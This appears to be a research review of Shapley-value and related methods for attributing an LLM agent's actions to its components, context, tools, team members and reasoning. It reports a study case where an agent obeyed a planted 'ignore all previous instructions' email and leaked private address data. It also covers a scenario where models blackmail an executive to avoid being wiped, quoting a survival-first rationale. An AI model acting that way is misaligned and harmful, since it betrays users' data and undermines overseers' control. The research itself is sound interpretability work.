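Zhu and colleagues argue that SHAP cannot attribute credit among an agent's components. Perception, planning, reasoning and tool use form a pipeline, so most coalitions of these components are, in their words, "either undefined or trivially unsuccessful". They add that the components multiply one another's performance instead of contributing separate amounts. They do not support these claims with an experiment.

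A coalition that fails still has a value. If an agent needs all four components to succeed, $v$ is 1 for the complete agent and 0 for the other fifteen coalitions. Each component comes last in a quarter of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/4. These values are well defined but nearly useless, because they would also be 1/4 if any one component were enough.

Shapley values can also be used when the effects of an agent's parts multiply. Suppose an agent always succeeds, a weaker planner would halve its success rate, and a weaker memory would cut it by a tenth. With both weaker parts, the rate is 0.45. The Shapley values are 0.475 for the planner and 0.075 for the memory, so upgrading from the weaker planner matters more than upgrading from the weaker memory.

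In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 coalitions of five components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component was a block of instructions in the prompt of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Liu ran each coalition on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires facts from several articles, and on 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The table gives the exact Shapley values, on scales where a perfect score is 1.

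| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.177 | 0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| Reflection | 0.004 | 0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | 0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

The negative values suggest that planning instructions did harm. A formula that added a fixed amount for each component accounted for 92% of the variation in the HotpotQA scores, which contradicts the claim that components only multiply. But Liu's components are paragraphs of advice, and most are easier to remove than a pipeline stage.

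The exception was tool use, where Zhu and colleagues' argument has merit. The block of instructions for tool use also told the model how to submit its answer. Without that block, every HotpotQA score was below 0.1, partly because the agent had no way to answer. The 0.177 therefore combines the benefits of searching and of being able to answer.

Liu also warns that a component can hurt in one combination and help in another. Adding structured reasoning to tool use alone lowered the score by 0.068, while adding it to planning, tool use and reflection raised the score by 0.094, to 0.254. Those figures come from one random seed, and the four-component combination averaged 0.170 over ten seeds, so much of the reversal may be chance. The components also mattered far less with a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 0.396 with tool use alone and 0.398 with all five components.

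Replacing a component instead of removing it avoids most failed coalitions. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits an agent into planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules. Modules in the coalition run on the model under test, and the rest run on a small default model, Llama-3-8B, so all 16 combinations are working agents. Each module's Shapley value measures the gain from upgrading that module, so it depends on how weak the default model is.

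Some coalitions have no defined value because the outcome depends on something the missing component would have supplied. In *HiveMind*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a team of seven stock-trading agents: three analysts, three agents that turn the analyses into market outlooks, and a trader. They scored coalitions by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by the variability of returns. Half of the 128 coalitions have no trader and so never trade. Their returns don't vary, so the formula divides by zero.

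Xia and colleagues assign a value of zero to coalitions that cannot produce an output. The convention is reasonable, but it ranks a coalition that produces nothing above one that loses money, and choosing a different number would change the Shapley values. Skipping these coalitions, and reusing outputs that several coalitions share, reduced calls to the language model by more than 80%.

The objection is therefore strongest when the players are whole stages of a pipeline, because a developer already knows that every stage is necessary. It is weaker when the players are emails, notes, tools or individual steps, because an agent can often do without these.

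### Adding the history one step at a time

The awkward coalition of a note without its email never arises if the history joins in the order in which it happened. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, split a recorded run into components, each of which is an observation, such as a user message or tool result, or something the agent produced, such as a thought or a tool call. They then reveal the components to the model one at a time and measure how much each raises the log-probability of the action $a$ that the agent eventually took:

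$$g_i=\log p(a\mid C_1,\dots,C_i)-\log p(a\mid C_1,\dots,C_{i-1})$$

Each gain is a marginal contribution in a game where $v(S)$ is the log-probability of the action given the components in $S$. The method uses only the chronological order, so a history of 20 components takes 20 evaluations instead of about a million.

In the payment example, the email gets $\log(0.9/0.1)\approx2.2$ and the note gets 0. This matches the pattern from re-running, but only because the email made the payment likely as soon as it arrived. Suppose instead that a standing instruction tells the agent to pay one supplier's invoices, and an invoice from that supplier arrives later. The agent needs both texts to make the payment, but the invoice gets the whole gain because it came second.

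One of the paper's cases shows a similar difficulty. An agent was watching over a parcel when the user reported a heavy rainstorm. The agent recorded heavy rain and high risk in its memory, then moved the delivery from the front door to the garage. The memory step received the highest score. But the agent presumably would not have recorded a storm without the user's report, so a re-run with the report removed would attribute the move to the report.

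The method next scores the sentences inside the most influential components. It adds two quantities: the fall in log-probability when a sentence $s$ is missing, and the log-probability given $s$ alone minus that given the whole context $C$. The term for the whole context cancels, which leaves

$$\log p(a\mid s)-\log p(a\mid C\setminus s)$$

The score thus compares a sentence on its own with everything except that sentence. If two sentences were each enough to produce the payment, both would score 0, and an irrelevant sentence would score about −2.2. The ranking is sensible, but a sentence that scores 0 may still have had influence.

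Qian and colleagues tested this method on eight runs they designed themselves, with Llama-3.1-70B as both the agent and the model that scored the text. In one, a user asked about an email about a project. The email contained an instruction to ignore all previous instructions and send private address data to a stranger, and the agent obeyed. The method gave its highest component score to the email and its highest sentence score to the planted instruction. In another, an agent instructed to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced the recommendation to the user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had helped earn $800.

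Five people marked the sentences they thought had most likely led to each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had marked. The method's top sentence was among them 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for deleting one sentence at a time. These rates are consistent with 15 and 13 hits out of 16, so the difference may be only two cases. Because people supplied the answers, the test measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

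### Attribution and trace-based diagnosis

Another approach is to look for mistakes in the trace, the record of a run. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares this with attribution and concludes that attribution methods cannot reliably diagnose failures in agent runs.

The study used traces of an agent based on o4-mini attempting 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks and an agent based on GPT-4.1 attempting 33 web-research tasks. GPT-5 judged each trace on six points, such as whether the agent chose suitable tools and whether it kept an accurate picture of the situation. GPT-5 was not given the outcome of the task.

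On the airline tasks, the judge found errors in keeping track of the situation in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Runs with such an error succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the rest, a drop of 36 percentage points, or 49% in relative terms. These percentages fit 19 failures and 31 successes, although the paper elsewhere reports 22 and 28. On the web tasks, only two runs succeeded, too few to show which mistakes matter.

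The comparison with SHAP is weaker than Chaduvula and colleagues suggest in their conclusion, because they never applied SHAP to the agent. They applied it to a logistic regression trained to predict success from the judge's six labels. Alignment with the user's intent ranked first, at 0.473, followed by situation tracking at 0.422 and correct use of tools at 0.415. These values explain how the regression predicts success across many runs. They could not have located the faulty step in one run, because the regression's inputs don't include steps. A fair test would have used messages or tool results as players and rerun the agent.

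The trace labels also have limits. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that they support mainly correlational conclusions, and a hard task could cause both confusion and failure. Tool-use errors were more common in successful airline runs (45.2%) than in failed ones (31.6%). Still, a trace can show that an agent booked the wrong date at a certain step, which no division of credit would reveal. An investigator could use the trace to find a suspicious step, then correct that step and re-run the agent to see whether the outcome changes.

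### Tools as players

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) treats the agent's tools as the players and reruns the agent with different subsets of them. A separate model measures the value of each subset as how similar in meaning the new response is to the response with all the tools. With eight tools, the method samples about 130 of the 256 subsets.

Horovicz tested the method with GPT-4o-mini on arithmetic, stock-price and encyclopaedia questions. When four irrelevant tools, such as a music player, were added to three relevant ones, the expected tool scored 0.53 on average and the irrelevant ones 0.07. The expected tool scored highest on six of seven questions. Removing the highest-scoring tool lowered the similarity by 0.67, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool. This removal test is a weaker check than it appears, because the scores already include the effect of removing each tool on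 its own.

Similarity to the original response also does not measure quality. A tool that supplied a false stock price would get high credit, since the response would change without it. The calculator scored 0.74 to 0.98 on "Calculate (5+6)*3", which the model could probably do unaided, so the score may reflect changed wording more than a worse answer. The method suits a developer who wants to know which tools shaped a response. It does not show the order in which the agent needed them, and Horovicz notes that it covers only a single question and answer.

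### Agents in teams

When several agents work together, removing one can change what all the others write. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) therefore treats re-running as too computationally demanding and unstable, and calculates Shapley values from a single recorded run. A language model identifies the statements in the final output that earn points, traces each back to earlier statements, and records which agent supplied each link. The software then works out which sets of agents were sufficient for each statement and divides that statement's points among the agents.

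In one of their examples, agent B supplies evidence, agent C rewrites it, and agent E writes the final answer from B's version. Agents B and E are sufficient without C, so each gets half the credit and C gets none. The note in the payment example is also a rewrite. If the payment drew directly on the email, this method would give note-writing no credit, as re-running does. If the payment drew on the note, both would be necessary and would share the credit. A transcript may not show which text the model used, so the division of credit can depend on how the judging model reads the transcript.

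Jiang and colleagues compared their method with exact Shapley values for teams of three agents on 50 medical questions. It needed 13.7 model calls per question instead of 95.9. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with the exact ones, compared with 0.58 for removing one agent at a time. They describe these agents as working independently, without interactions. If that were strictly true, removing one agent at a time would give the exact Shapley values, so the agents' answers must have overlapped or the scoring varied between runs.

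The recorded run shows the route that information took, but not whether another agent would have supplied it if one had not. It can also miss an agent that contributes little content but controls the others. Jiang and colleagues found that, in more complex teams, such agents could make the whole system fail when they received false information.

Credit for each agent can also serve as a training signal. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines a Shapley-based reward for each agent with rewards for a correct final answer and for efficient tool use. Its system outperformed earlier multi-agent methods by 14% on average, but this figure reflects all three rewards together.

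### Editing reasoning and sampling it again

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text becomes an input to the action. The simplest way to test a sentence's influence is to delete or rewrite it, but this may produce reasoning that the model would never write. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) instead keep the text before the sentence and sample many continuations from the model.

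Researchers studied a scenario in which an AI assistant at a company learns from emails that an executive plans to wipe it that afternoon and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers took 20 such responses from each of four models and generated 100 new continuations for every sentence.

They then tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Sentences written by hand or copied from other responses barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. Of the model's own sentences, 11% had no visible effect on the text immediately after the insertion, compared with 25% to 28% of the others.

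Editing the reasoning can therefore lead to underestimates of its influence, much as off-manifold inputs can distort marginal Shapley values. The two kinds of insertion may also differ in content. A sentence where the model expresses doubt may announce a change of plan as well, which could explain part of the larger effect.

Models also tend to restore what an investigator removes. A model may state a deleted plan again three sentences later, just as the agent in the payment example could reread the email and write a new note. Macar and colleagues counted how many times they had to resample before an idea stopped reappearing, and measured its effect only in continuations where it never reappeared. By this measure, sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect than most, although the simpler measure had shown similar effects for every kind of sentence.

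Another of their experiments shows how an input can keep influencing a model after it is removed. A model answered multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion. For each of 40 questions, the researchers chose a response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied its reasoning, one sentence at a time, into a prompt that had no hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, which suggests that the hint had biased many small steps in the reasoning. The result of copying all the sentences is less informative, because complete reasoning would be expected to lead to its own conclusion. Measuring the hint's influence by deleting it just before the final answer would have missed most of this effect.

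### Randomness, cost and side effects

An agent can act differently each time it reads the same text, so a coalition's value is a probability that takes many runs to estimate. In the payment example, 100 runs for each of the four coalitions give each Shapley value a standard error of 0.03. With ten runs per coalition, the standard error is about 0.1, a quarter of the value.

*llmSHAP* (2025) shows that if the software stores one output for each coalition and reuses it, efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom hold exactly. This makes the arithmetic consistent, but each stored output is still a single random sample. Suppose the software runs each coalition once and the agent does not pay when it sees only the email, which has a 10% chance. If the other three runs go as expected, the note gets a value of 1 and the email gets 0. These values satisfy the axioms but are badly wrong about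 the agent. All four runs give their most likely result only 66% of the time.

Investigators with access to the model's probabilities can avoid some of this sampling, as Qian and colleagues did. But they then measure the probability of one exact text, and an agent could make the same payment with many wordings.

For a history of 20 components, sampling 100 orders requires evaluating up to 2,000 coalitions, or up to 40,000 runs if each coalition is run 20 times. Resampling also takes a lot of computation, since 100 continuations for each of 100 sentences makes 10,000 continuations. Macar and colleagues consider their method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring an agent as it works.

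Re-running an agent can also repeat the effects of its actions, such as paying the invoice twice in the payment example, so investigators need a copy of the system that doesn't send real payments or messages. They can replay a recorded tool result only while the agent makes the same call. If it makes a different call, they have to simulate the result.

The agent's stored memory needs resetting as well. If the note from the original run is still on disk during a re-run without the email, the probability of payment stays at 0.9 and the email appears to have had no effect.

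### Why influence does not establish intent

A value of 0.8 for the email means the email made the payment much more likely. The value could be 0.8 whether the agent paid a genuine invoice as its owner wished, obeyed a fraudster's hidden instruction, or mistook a reminder for a bill, so it does not show what the agent was trying to do.

A low value for a stated motive is also hard to interpret. In the blackmail scenario, some models wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Macar and colleagues found that these sentences were the easiest to remove and had almost no effect on the final response. They suggest that such statements may be rationalisations rather than causes, but say that the result is not definitive evidence about self-preservation because their method does not examine the model's internals.

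Redundancy is another possible explanation. Deleting the sentence about survival leaves the emails about the planned wipe in the prompt, just as deleting the note leaves the email. The threat could therefore influence the model whether or not the model restates it. Rerunning the scenario without the planned wipe would test the influence of the threat itself.

Even a large effect in that test would show only that the threat matters, not why. The model might be protecting itself, or it might be imitating stories in which a threatened machine fights back. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need to observe the model in many other situations, including some where blackmail would not prevent the wipe and others where the model could survive by harmless means.
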